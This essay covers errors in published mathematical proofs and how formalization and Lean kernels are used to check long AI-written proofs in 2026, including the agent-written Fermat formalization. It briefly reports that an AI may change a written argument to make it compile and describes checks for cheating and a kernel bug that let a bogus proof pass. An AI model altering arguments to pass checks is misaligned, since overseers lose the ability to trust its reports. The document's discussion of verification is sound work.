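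Voevodsky thought this happened because readers hardly ever work through a technical argument that is difficult to check, resembles arguments they already accept, and comes from someone they trust. He had earned that trust, with two errors in about 60 papers by Nautilus's count. But if readers check an author's work less because errors have been rare, the errors that do occur will go unnoticed for longer.

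Referees say they are tempted to trust papers by well-known mathematicians. One mathematician quoted by Geist and colleagues described refereeing a famous colleague's 50-page paper. The result seems plausible, the referee can't tell whether the remaining doubts come from ignorance, and time is short, so the referee tends to believe the paper and leave the responsibility with its author. Several of Greiffenhagen's interviewees defended giving known authors some benefit of the doubt, because the system would break down if every paper got the scrutiny that a new PhD's paper gets. They also said that this trust covers only the areas in which the author has done good work, and that a referee will look harder when the author moves into a new one.

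An unknown author can get a quick and careful reading if the claim is exciting enough. In 2013 the *Annals* received a paper on gaps between prime numbers by Yitang Zhang, whom almost nobody in the field had heard of. According to the newsletter of the Institute for Advanced Study, the editors saw its importance immediately, experts who happened to be visiting the institute refereed it, and the journal accepted it three weeks later. Zhang knew no one who could check the work, so after finishing it he had spent two months going over the details himself.

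### Counting the errors

Nobody knows what share of published proofs are wrong. Joseph Grcar's 2013 article *Errors and Corrections in Mathematics Literature* measured how often journals publish corrections, but Grcar noted that authors report few errors this way. A low correction rate could therefore mean that the papers are sound or that authors rarely correct them.

*Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) examines the 84 reviews that George Bergman, a Berkeley algebraist and an unusually careful reader, wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which reviews papers after publication. Lamport judged that 28 of them, a third, reported a serious error, meaning a false statement in a proof or result that the author had believed. In 11 of the 28 papers, a result itself was incorrect. At least two of those results were wrong because they relied on other papers in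 which Bergman had found errors.

Lamport warns against applying these numbers to all of mathematics, though he knows of no reason why other fields should be very different. The papers were all in Bergman's specialty, and even a random sample of 84 would only place the error rate between about 24% and 44%. Deciding which errors are serious is also subjective. Lamport classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and takes some comfort in having counted 17 errors both times. But the second time, he was unsure about one review and classified it so that the totals would match, which makes the agreement less impressive. The true figure for these papers could also be higher than a third, since even Bergman may have missed some errors.

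Both counts include only errors that somebody found. Comparing the lists of two independent readers gives an estimate of the rest. Suppose one reader finds 10 serious errors in a batch of papers, another finds 8, and 4 errors are on both lists. The second reader caught 4 of the first reader's 10, or 40%, so the 8 errors on the second list are probably about 40% of the total. That puts the total at about 20. The two readers found 14 different errors, so they both missed about 6. Mathematics journals produce little data of this kind because they usually ask for only one referee report per paper. Even with such data, the estimate would probably be too low, because experts tend to skip the same plausible passages.

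Agreement between referees is a poor measure of how well they catch errors. Geist and colleagues found signs that reviewers agree more often in mathematical fields, mainly theoretical computer science, than in neuroscience or information science. But a referee's recommendation depends on taste as well as correctness, and two referees may agree on a flawed paper because neither checked it.

### What refereeing does well

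Most errors are repairable, which is one reason mathematics can work even if a third of papers contain a serious error. In 17 of Lamport's 28 flawed papers, Bergman reported a faulty proof but no false result. In a discussion on the Isabelle users' mailing list, Eberl said that formalizing almost any substantial proof will turn up mistakes or missing cases, but that most of them are easy to fix and too minor to publish. Mathematicians also tend to have reasons for believing a theorem besides its written proof, such as its agreement with known cases, which makes it more likely that a broken proof can be fixed.

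Referees also judge whether a result is new and important, which a kernel cannot do. In an earlier article, Greiffenhagen (2023) describes how top journals first ask senior experts for a quick opinion on a paper's importance, and have someone check its correctness only if that opinion is favorable. Journals adopted this practice partly because submissions were increasing and checking is slow.

After publication, a theorem undergoes a longer test as people apply it to new cases and combine it with other results. If it is false, they may run into a contradiction. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that mistakes are usually found this way, and one thought that authors find more of them than anyone else. Another interviewee, while correcting the printer's proofs of a paper, noticed a serious mistake that the referee had missed and withdrew the paper. Someone else proved the result two years later.

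This test is most reliable for important papers, since a mistake in a paper that nobody uses may never be found. It can be slow even for a paper that many people use. Voevodsky's lemma was false, but a weaker lemma was enough to prove everything people used it for, so their theorems were true and they had no reason to suspect a problem.

### The load in 2026

AI models have made research papers much easier to write, and the number that need refereeing has jumped. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more if they did nothing. The list STOC has since posted contains 1,665. The program committee has 99 members, so each would have to read about 17 papers even if every paper had only one reader. If each reading took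 nine hours, as in mathematics, the total would be about 15,000 hours. Outside reviewers will do some of this work, but other conferences need reviewers too. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year.

The STOC organizers are also worried about authors who don't understand their own papers, since a model can now make progress on an important open problem for someone who knows little about it. New rules in STOC's call for papers limit each author to five submissions. All authors must be human, give their names, take full responsibility for the paper and post it publicly. They may use language models if they disclose any substantial use. Reviewers may use them too. Reviewers need not read past the first twelve pages.

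Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas and difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. The video is a reasonable test of whether the author understands the argument, but weak evidence that the argument is correct. Kempe and Wiles understood their proofs very well and could have given excellent talks about them before anyone found the errors.

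ICLR uses track records more directly. It lets most authors submit 20 papers, but people who have never published at a major conference in the field can submit only one. Limits like these reduce the amount of reading without making it more reliable. Feige (2026) argues in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI tools can make reviewing both faster and better. But a reviewing model, like a translating one, may share the author's misunderstandings.

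### Refereeing what a model wrote

Much of a referee's skill carries over to text written by a model. An expert can still find the crucial step, ask whether the method is strong enough, try special cases and judge whether the result matters. For a famous problem, experts will do this whoever the author is. The results that OpenAI released in the fall of 2026 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. The computer scientist Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof closely with the help of GPT-6 Astra and several leading experts, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. She then gave talks explaining the proof to others in the field.

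Skipping plausible passages is harder to justify when a model wrote the proof. Referees can skip them in a human's proof partly because the author has done careful work in the area and would be embarrassed by a bad mistake. A model can write a plausible passage whether or not the argument behind it is right. Referees also become suspicious when an author suddenly gives less detail, but a model that writes equally smoothly throughout may not provide that clue.

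The author's own checking may also be missing. Zhang spent two months checking his proof, and Wiles could answer nearly all of Katz's questions because he knew the proof better than anyone. People who submit a model's proof without understanding it can't check it or answer a referee's questions themselves. They can pass the questions on to the model, but then somebody has to check the answers. Later use won't reliably expose errors either when hundreds of results appear on the same day, because few will get the attention the Unique Games proof received.

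A model's track record might be more informative than a person's reputation. Experts could check a random sample of the model's proofs line by line and publish the error rate. But the rate would apply only to that model and that kind of problem, so someone would have to measure it again for each new version.

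## What formalizing human proofs has revealed about their errors

A referee can skip a passage that looks routine, but someone formalizing the same proof has to supply every step. Formalizing human proofs is therefore the closest thing mathematics has to a line-by-line audit. The famous projects have all confirmed the theorems they set out to check. Several others found errors in the published proofs, and in a few cases mathematicians had to find a new argument.

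### The best-known projects

In 2005, Georges Gonthier announced a formal proof of the four-color theorem, written in Rocq and based on a proof that Neil Robertson and three colleagues had published in 1997. The 1997 proof is simpler than Appel and Haken's but still needs a computer to check 633 map configurations. Its readers had to trust that the programs did what the text required. Gonthier confirmed the theorem by formalizing the text and the programs together, in about 60,000 lines, taking no part of the argument on trust.

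Gonthier then led a team that formalized the Feit–Thompson theorem, which says that every finite group with an odd number of elements can be built from commutative pieces. The original 1963 proof fills 255 pages. The team worked from two later books that reorganize it, and finished in 2012 with about 170,000 lines of Rocq, including the algebra that the books assume. They found no serious error. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) mentions a separate Lean formalization by Yawara Ishida, and *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a third version built by AI agents, so the theorem has now been checked in two proof assistants.

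Hales's team completed Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, in August 2014. It covers both the text and the computer calculations that the referees could not certify. Most of it is in HOL Light, but the team used Isabelle to classify the proof's planar graphs, and the HOL Light theorem assumes that classification. A person therefore has to confirm that the two systems' statements agree. Flyspeck found faults in the original proof. Tobias Nipkow and colleagues confirmed in 2006 that Hales's list of graphs was complete, but cut it from 5,128 to 2,771. In 2010 Hales and five colleagues published errata for the original proof. Hales also rewrote much of the text to make it easier to formalize, so Flyspeck verifies a revised proof of the theorem rather than the 1998 manuscript.

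The Liquid Tensor Experiment is unusual because the proof's author, Peter Scholze, had doubts about it himself. He had proved that part of functional analysis still works with condensed sets, which he and Dustin Clausen propose as a replacement for topological spaces. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, he worked the proof out in his head during one week in July 2019, and it had so many interacting parts that he could not be sure he hadn't missed something. In December 2020 he publicly asked Lean users to check it. On May 29, 2021, about a dozen mathematicians finished formalizing the part he trusted least. They completed the step from this part to the main theorem in July 2022. Scholze reported that the written proof was correct up to slight imprecisions.

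The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture concerns sets of vectors that are almost closed under addition. In November 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao posted a proof of about 30 pages for vectors of zeros and ones. By early December, before any journal had refereed the paper, Tao and a group of volunteers had formalized the whole proof in Lean, including the facts about entropy that it needed. They found no substantive errors.

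In 2026, formalization confirmed the sphere packing theorems in dimensions 8 and 24. Maryna Viazovska's proof for dimension 8 is about 25 pages long, and the proof for dimension 24, by Viazovska and four colleagues, is 17. According to *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026), Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska began formalizing the dimension 8 proof in March 2024, and people and an AI model called Gauss together completed the formal proof that the E₈ lattice gives the densest packing. Gauss's developer, Math Inc., then formalized the dimension 24 proof in about 200,000 lines.

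### The divided-power error

The best-known error found by formalizing a proof concerns divided powers. The expression xⁿ/n! is common in algebra and calculus, but some number systems do not allow division by n!. In the 1950s Henri Cartan introduced divided powers, operations that follow the same rules as xⁿ/n! without requiring division. In 1965 Norbert Roby published a way to attach a universal algebra of divided powers to any module. A module is like a vector space, except that its coefficients may come from a system without division. The algebra is written Γ_R(M), where M is the module and R is its system of coefficients.

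Defining the algebra is easy. It is much harder to prove that divided powers exist on it, because the same element can be written as a sum of products in many ways, and the rules have to give the same answer for all of them. In Lemma 8 of his proof, Roby needed to pass from R to another system of coefficients, S. The correct rule, which he had proved himself two years earlier, is

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M),

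where "S ⊗" means extending the coefficients from R to S. As Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, explain, Roby misquoted it as

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(M)

and used this to transfer divided powers from Γ_R(M) to Γ_S(M).

The second rule fails when R is the real numbers and S and M are both the complex numbers. Over the reals, M has two coordinates, so the left side consists of polynomials in two variables. Over the complex numbers, M has only one coordinate, so the right side consists of polynomials in one variable. In the correct rule, S ⊗ M has two coordinates, so the sides match.

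Much depended on Roby's theorem. In the 1970s Pierre Berthelot used the algebra to develop crystalline cohomology, one of the tools behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A ring that Jean-Marc Fontaine introduced to study number-theoretic symmetries rests on the same algebra. Most people who use these theories treat the underlying algebra as a black box. Antoine Chambert-Loir found the mistake in 2024, nearly 60 years after publication, when the Imperial College project on Fermat's Last Theorem needed this material in Lean. A news summary that Wheeler quoted on a mailing list about another proof checker calls the discovery accidental.

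The error gave little reason to doubt the theorem itself, because Roby had published a second, simpler proof in 1968, and Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had sketched another in the appendix to a 1978 book. Bernstein notes in *Proof errors*, a running list of mistakes in published proofs, that the appendix apparently had errors too, though Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández consider its argument satisfactory. In a 2025 talk in Paris, *Sur la formalisation des puissances divisées*, Chambert-Loir explained that Roby's original proof can also be repaired by generalizing the argument of its Lemma 12, and that the repaired proof is simpler than the original.

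In the version that he and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández put into Lean, they first replace R by a ring of polynomials with integer coefficients and enlarge that to its field of fractions, where they can divide by n! and xⁿ/n! makes sense. They then show that these powers restrict to the polynomial ring, carry them down to R, and pass to the module M, checking at each stage that the powers remain well defined. By the end of 2025 this argument was in Lean except for another theorem of Roby's, which says that the algebra of a free module has the expected basis. They used that theorem as an axiom until somebody could formalize its proof.

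### Proofs that had to be replaced

The repair was harder in the classification of finite simple groups, whose quasithin gap took until 2004 to close. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a formal proof of the whole classification, written by AI agents directed by its engineers and mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the human proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Most of the problems the agents found were typos, table errors or dropped hypotheses, but 34 were serious enough for Axiom to call noteworthy. Bernstein credits the project with counterexamples to more than 30 published claims.

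The worst of these was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, describes the theorem as a technical result that helps show that the list of simple groups is complete. It classifies the groups in which a certain subgroup with an odd number of elements is not where one would hope to find it. John Walter's 1986 proof relied on a closure claim, namely that some operation never leads outside a given collection of groups. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the claim fails for PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, on a new theorem that avoids the false claim and builds on Solomon's 1976 work. The Unbalanced Group Theorem and the classification are both true, but an essential part of the proof was wrong for 40 years.

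Smaller projects have had similar experiences. While formalizing Vladimir Shchur's theorem about nearly shortest paths in curved spaces, Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in the main proof. He and Shchur published a corrected argument in 2019, in the same journal as the original. In the mailing-list discussion by Paulson and colleagues, Manuel Eberl points to an economics article whose proof could not easily be repaired. The problem was eventually solved by proving a stronger statement, which required a much more complicated proof.

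Few of the errors found by formalizing proofs are reported in journals. Eberl says that even when a mistake is less trivial, authors answer a polite email only about half the time. Rodriguez Caballero found a gap in a one-page 2001 note on Pythagorean triples and sent the journal a note filling it.

### What kinds of error turn up

Human proofs commonly miss cases, often very small ones. In October 2023 Tao was formalizing one of his own papers, about an inequality, when Lean required a proof that n − 3 is positive, which is false for n = 3. The paper contains the expression ½ log((n − 1)/(n − k − 1)), whose denominator is zero when n = 3 and k = 2. The argument worked for n ≥ 8, and Tao could handle smaller values by cruder methods after changing some constants. A reader interested in large n would have had little reason to try n = 3.

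Proofs can omit hypotheses that experts know are needed but don't think to mention or prove. Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem says, roughly, that two people who start with the same beliefs cannot knowingly "agree to disagree". *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that Axiom's system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. Scott Kominers, an economist who had taught the theorem dozens of times, asked his colleagues about the assumption. They said that it made sense and that Aumann would know, giving him the same benefit of the doubt that referees give trusted authors.

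| Kind of error | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing case | n = 3 and k = 2 in Tao's inequality | Separate argument for small n |
| Wrong constant or number | Table entries in papers on simple groups | Corrected entry |
| Missing or unproved hypothesis | The assumption in Aumann's proof | State it, or prove it |
| False lemma | Roby's misquoted rule, Walter's closure claim | New argument, sometimes a new theorem |
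| False theorem | The main theorem of a 2006 physics paper | None for the theorem as published |

The physics paper is the only case in the table whose main result failed. In the others, formalization changed the proof but not the theorem. A 2014 message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, *formal proofs /query*, asked whether a formalization had ever exposed a major error that nobody could fix for a substantial time, reopening a problem that mathematicians considered settled. Its author thought this unlikely, since people would have heard about it. The Unbalanced Group Theorem is perhaps the closest case so far in pure mathematics, but Axiom announced the error and the new proof together.

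Axiom's project alone found dozens of false claims, most of which turned out not to matter much. An author usually needs only part of a lemma, so when the lemma is false, a weaker version is often enough, as it was for Voevodsky.

### Why famous theorems are a biased sample

The projects described at the start of this section confirmed all seven theorems they checked. That would be weak evidence about mathematics in general even if the theorems had been a random sample. If 10% of published theorems were false, seven chosen at random would still all be true with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

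The proofs formalized so far are not a random sample, because the community, as Buzzard (2026) says in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, has always chosen targets that look impressive but are within reach of its tools. The four-color theorem, the Feit–Thompson theorem and the Kepler conjecture have long proofs, but the objects they concern are graphs, finite groups and spheres, which a first-year student can understand. Companies that want to show off their software choose in the same way. Nearly all the formalized theorems that Hales (2026) gives as examples in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* are famous. Buzzard, who led the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, remarks that everyone knows the theorem's proof is fine, and the AI-written formal proof that Anthropic completed in August has confirmed this.

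Many people have read a famous theorem, and other mathematicians have usually tested it by using it, so its worst errors have probably been found before anyone starts to formalize it. Completed projects are also a biased sample, because nobody can finish a formal proof of a false theorem. A team that chose one would either discover the mistake or get stuck, and a stuck team may never publish.

False theorems do exist outside this sample. Bernstein's list includes retractions of theorems published in the *Annals of Mathematics* and *Inventiones Mathematicae*, two of the most selective journals. People found most of the errors on the list without a proof assistant.

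The classification of finite simple groups is a better sample in that many of the papers behind it are technical and have had few readers since the 1980s, even though the theorem is famous. Lamport found an error in a third of the papers in his sample. At that rate, about 170 of the roughly 500 articles in the classification would contain one. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy problems. These figures are hard to compare, because Lamport and Axiom used different standards and one paper can contain several problems. Axiom's count may also be too low. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal proof follows the original one, but an agent that proves a result its own way may never notice that the published argument fails.

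### What people learn by formalizing

A finished formal proof shows readers that the theorem is true, but its writers often learn more because they had to find out what each step needs. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández discovered that their definition of divided powers never uses subtraction, so they could state it for semirings, which have addition and multiplication but not necessarily subtraction. They still assumed that multiplication is commutative, since nobody seems to have a good definition without that assumption.

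Formalizers also look for simpler arguments, because they have to write out whatever the original takes for granted. Scholze's proof relied on a construction whose existence is proved with results from another field, and Johan Commelin, who led the Lean work, found an explicit substitute that was easier to formalize. Gonthier could not appeal to pictures of maps, so he defined maps combinatorially and found a combinatorial counterpart of the fact that a closed curve separates its inside from its outside. After the Freiman–Ruzsa project, Jyun-Jie Liao lowered the exponent in the theorem from 12 to 11. The volunteers could update the formal proof quickly because Lean flagged the lines that no longer worked.

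People can miss such lessons when a machine formalizes the proof. *FormaTheoria* reports that its agents took less time than the human team had needed for the Feit–Thompson theorem but wrote substantially more code, which it leaves to future work to improve. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had to set up a separate audit to learn how Anthropic's formal proof related to the papers it was based on. He found that some intermediate results were narrower than the published ones or used different definitions, but none of the differences he investigated showed an error in the literature. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn more generally that an AI may change the written argument to make it compile.

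Axiom's errata show that a machine-run project can still produce an audit, but only if the agents work from the published argument and someone wants a record of every place where the argument fails.

### Arguments that nobody has read

A new argument from a model is more like a mathematician's newly finished manuscript than like the four-color theorem, because nobody has taught it, applied it or tried to refute it. The record of famous theorems is therefore weak evidence of how often such arguments are right. Scholze's theorem and the Freiman–Ruzsa proof are somewhat closer comparisons, since both were recent, but the mathematicians who proved them are among the best alive and had strong reasons to be careful.

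An error in a model's argument should also worry an overseer more than one in an established proof. When Chambert-Loir found the flaw in Roby's lemma, mathematicians had used the theorem successfully for decades, so they were right to expect a repair. If a model's argument is the only reason to believe its conclusion, an error in a step the conclusion depends on removes most of that reason. The conclusion may still be true, but somebody has to find another argument before relying on it.

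Xena reports that three of the papers OpenAI released in October have been retracted because of a sign error. All three were among the roughly 400 that came without Lean code. That is less than 1%, but that rate includes only errors noticed in the first five weeks, and Roby's error lasted almost 60 years.

A good step-level checker will probably flag something in almost any long argument, since Eberl and others find gaps in nearly every human proof they formalize. Most of these flags will be for faults like those in Tao's paper, which the author can fix in an afternoon. An overseer will keep more true results by letting the model repair its steps than by rejecting the whole argument. The overseer should also save the original version, because the repaired one doesn't show how often the model was wrong.

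## Checking long machine-written proofs in 2026

In 2026, AI models began to write formal proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Some prove theorems that people had already proved on paper, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Others prove results that models found themselves. Either way, people read a short statement of the theorem and rely on the kernel to check almost everything else.

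### A tree of statements

Dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote the Fermat proof together on Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. The platform stores the statement of each theorem separately from its proofs (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Prove2Me*). Anyone can post a statement in Lean with a description in ordinary language, and nobody can edit it afterward. An agent can prove the statement by submitting a theorem that matches it exactly, or refute it by proving its negation.

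A proof may use other statements on the platform, including ones that nobody has proved yet. The paper's example is Hao Huang's 2019 theorem about cubes in n dimensions. The corners of such a cube are strings of n zeros and ones, and two corners are neighbors if their strings differ in one place. Huang proved that any set of more than half the corners includes one with at least √n neighbors in the set. The main lemmas concern eigenvalues, numbers that measure how much a matrix stretches certain vectors:

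1. A certain matrix has a row and a column for each corner, 1 or −1 for each pair of neighbors, and 0 elsewhere. Half of its 2ⁿ eigenvalues are √n and the other half are −√n.
2. If k rows and the matching columns are deleted from a symmetric matrix, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the (k + 1)th largest of the original.
3. In a matrix of this kind, some corner has at least as many neighbors as the largest eigenvalue.

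Keeping more than half of the corners means deleting fewer than half of the rows. The first two lemmas then imply that the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is at least √n, and the theorem follows from the third. Lean can check this derivation before anyone has proved the lemmas. Each lemma becomes a separate task, and the platform marks the theorem as proved once every lemma has a proof.

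A lemma posted this way can be false. In the project on Huang's theorem, one agent relied on a lemma that lacked a boundary condition, and a second agent disproved it. The first agent then posted a corrected version, which was enough to finish that branch of the proof.

People who start a project on Prove2Me must approve the main theorem, its definitions and the most important lemmas before work begins. Agents add the remaining lemmas without human review. For people who can't read Lean, an agent that sees only the formal code translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics. One of these translations showed that a statement about a number n also covered n = 0. A person comparing a translation with the original informal statement still has to trust that the agent translated the Lean code correctly.

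### Eleven days in August

According to Anthropic, Claude's first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped coordinating effectively. Columbia DAPLab (2026) adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. The successful run, on Prove2Me, lasted from August 7 to August 17. It produced a proof with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,511 theorems, an average of almost two theorems a minute. People sometimes suggested priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

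The proof follows a 1995 account of Wiles's argument. A solution of Fermat's equation would produce a strange elliptic curve, called a Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that the curve is modular, meaning it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Theorems of Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet then show that this form would have to belong to a collection that is empty, so there can't be a solution. In a post quoted on Hacker News, Buzzard notes that the new argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. An earlier formal proof covers the smaller odd primes.

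The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's part, but they finished that part the same evening. They had expected another step to take weeks, but it took just over two hours, mostly because one agent had already written the hard part for something else.

### How the agents reviewed one another

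Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked informally whether it was true, by recalling the literature, working through examples and arguing in ordinary language. These reviews caught several false statements early. On the ninth day an agent found that a statement was false as written, and within three hours the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it.

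Some false lemmas passed review. On the morning of the last day, a reviewing agent approved one, and another agent refuted it by computing a case the reviewer had only argued about. No proof had used the lemma yet.

About an hour and a half before the run ended, an agent objected to another lemma that had passed review. The reviewer had canceled a common factor from both sides of an equation where this isn't allowed. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 2 × 3 and 2 × 9 both come to 6, although 3 and 9 are different hours. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction. Earlier that evening, Claude had started to make a similar mistake in its own work but noticed it without help.

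Anthropic does not say how many statements the agents reviewed or how many were false, and Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so we can't calculate a miss rate from these episodes. The miss rate hardly matters for the final theorem, because as long as Lean is sound, a false lemma can't be proved and any branch that needs it can't be completed. Bad reviews would have wasted the agents' time without letting them prove a false theorem. A careless review is more dangerous in step-level verification, where it can accept a mistranslated step.

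### From "Proved" to a finished check

The platform marked the theorem as proved at 10 p.m. on August 17. When someone on the team asked whether the whole proof was now formalized, Claude replied that an independent recheck was still needed. Prove2Me had compiled each proof separately and assumed the statements it depended on. Someone still had to confirm that the proofs fit together, with no gaps or circular dependencies.

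The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. A day later they built everything as a single Lean project, set up to fail if the final theorem depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator then confirmed that the theorem was the intended one and replayed the proof through the official kernel. The checker nanoda, with small published changes to make it faster, also accepted the proof. These checks mattered because Lean can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that allowed a bogus proof of the same theorem to appear with check marks beside it.

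Buzzard also looked for cheating. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled the code himself and asked an agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor part of a proof. He read the 100 or so lines it found and saw that they defined a convenient command for writing proofs. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely. He relied on the agent's list being complete, although the outside kernel gives some protection if it wasn't.

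### Why narrow definitions in the middle do no harm

Claude wrote its own definitions for much of the mathematics between the axioms and the final theorem, and some are narrower than the usual ones. Its definition of "modular", for example, refers to a particular equation for a curve, and its versions of the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and Wiles cover only the cases the proof needs. It may seem that a bad definition could make the final theorem weaker than it looks.

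To see why it can't, let M be whatever Claude's definition of "modular" really means. In simplified form, the proof establishes three things about semistable curves, the kind of elliptic curve that Wiles's argument covers:

1. Any solution of Fermat's equation gives a semistable curve that is a Frey curve.
2. Every semistable curve has property M.
3. No semistable Frey curve has property M.

Together these claims imply that there are no solutions, whatever M means. If M were defined so that no curve had it, the second claim would be false, since semistable curves exist. If every curve had it, the third claim would mean that there are no semistable Frey curves, and Claude would have had to prove that without using modularity. The kernel makes sure that M has the same meaning throughout.

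The final statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers from Mathlib, and doesn't mention M or any of Claude's other definitions. The project also derives Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The narrow definitions matter to anyone who wants to use the intermediate results. The project's documentation warns against citing any of them as a formalization of the general classical theorem, and says the proof "has not been refereed as mathematics". A mathematician who needs Ribet's theorem, for instance, would have to read Claude's version and the definitions behind it.

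### What the Fermat proof adds

Buzzard thinks the formal proof adds very little to confidence in the theorem. He already put the probability that Wiles's proof is correct at 99.9%, and he thinks most number theorists would say 100%. He is quoted on Hacker News (2026) as saying that the formalization "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing".

He is much more impressed by what it shows about formalization. The agents formalized thousands of pages of mathematics in eleven days, and if they can do that for Fermat's Last Theorem, they can probably formalize new research as it appears. Checking is most useful for new research because nobody has had decades to find the mistakes.

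### A question of Grothendieck's

Buzzard had already used a formal proof this way in July, as he describes in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a blog post that skybrian quotes at length on a discussion site. On July 11, a correspondent told him that OpenAI's model Sol had answered a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck's and sent a 12-page PDF. Buzzard replied that he was not reading informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later, Anthropic's model Fable had written one.

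The question is about group schemes, which are roughly groups described by polynomial equations. In an ordinary group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether the same is true of group schemes. Sol's counterexample has order 4, but combining an element with itself four times does not always give the identity.

The Lean file was 1,076 lines long. Buzzard scanned it to make sure it contained only theorems and would not, for example, delete his files. He then checked that the proof compiled and that its final statement was the existence of a counterexample, expressed using only concepts from Mathlib. The checks took less than five minutes and convinced him. Buzzard had once spent a week on the problem, so he knew what the statement should be. Someone without that background would have needed more time or an expert.

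He was relying on the kernel. Two weeks later, a bug let Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture get past it, but a file of ordinary theorems could not have triggered that bug. The counterexample was also short enough for people to study later, and Buzzard suggested submitting it to Mathlib, where human reviewers would see it.

### The Erdős counterexample, with and without assumptions

The other case in Buzzard's post took much longer. In May, OpenAI announced a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Several mathematicians had read the informal proof before the announcement and believed it. Within about a week, the company Logical Intelligence had a formal version, but it assumed two textbook theorems without proof because Mathlib did not yet contain them.

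Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) reports that this version has 33,087 lines. The company's system began with about 30 unproved assumptions and removed all but two. Both are about groups built from a chosen prime number. In these groups, d is the number of generators (the elements needed to produce all the others) and r is the number of relations (the basic equations between the generators).

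The Golod–Shafarevich inequality, d² < 4r, holds for every finite group of this kind with more than one element. The other theorem gives r ≤ d + c for certain groups that come from number systems, where c depends on the system. If such a group is finite, then d² < 4(d + c). When d = 6 and c = 2, this would mean 36 < 32, so the group must be infinite. The disproof needs number systems whose groups are infinite for this reason.

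A small change to these assumptions can let Lean prove anything. Leaving out "with more than one element", for example, would extend the inequality to the group with one element, where d and r are both 0. The assumption would then imply that 0 < 0. Buzzard found errors in the system's first statements of the two theorems, and the system corrected them in a second round. Eight people, five of them from outside the company, helped check the assumptions and the final statement. The kernel could not do this, since it accepts an assumption without checking its source.

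A month after the first version, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formal proof with no assumptions beyond the axioms. He had guided Sol for three weeks as it produced 1.2 million lines of Lean, about 36 times as many as in the first version. The code includes hard theorems about number systems whose formalization Buzzard still considered a fantasy in 2025. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer where it could do no damage, and found some of it decent and some horrible.

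The longer version is easier to check, even though nobody will read most of it. To check the shorter one, experts had to understand two theorems from advanced number theory and compare their formal versions with the textbooks. In the longer one, the kernel checks the proofs of those theorems, so the experts need to check only the statement about points in the plane.

### Lean versions of new results, and an error that wasn't there

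By the fall, AI companies were often publishing a Lean version with a new result. OpenAI did so for all ten results it released on August 1 (Willison, 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). The Navier–Stokes papers used Lean to claim a theorem before anyone had written a readable account of it, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science. One mathematician held back a result because it did not yet have a Lean proof. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released Lean versions of their proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, according to Aaronson. Lean also accepted OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes.

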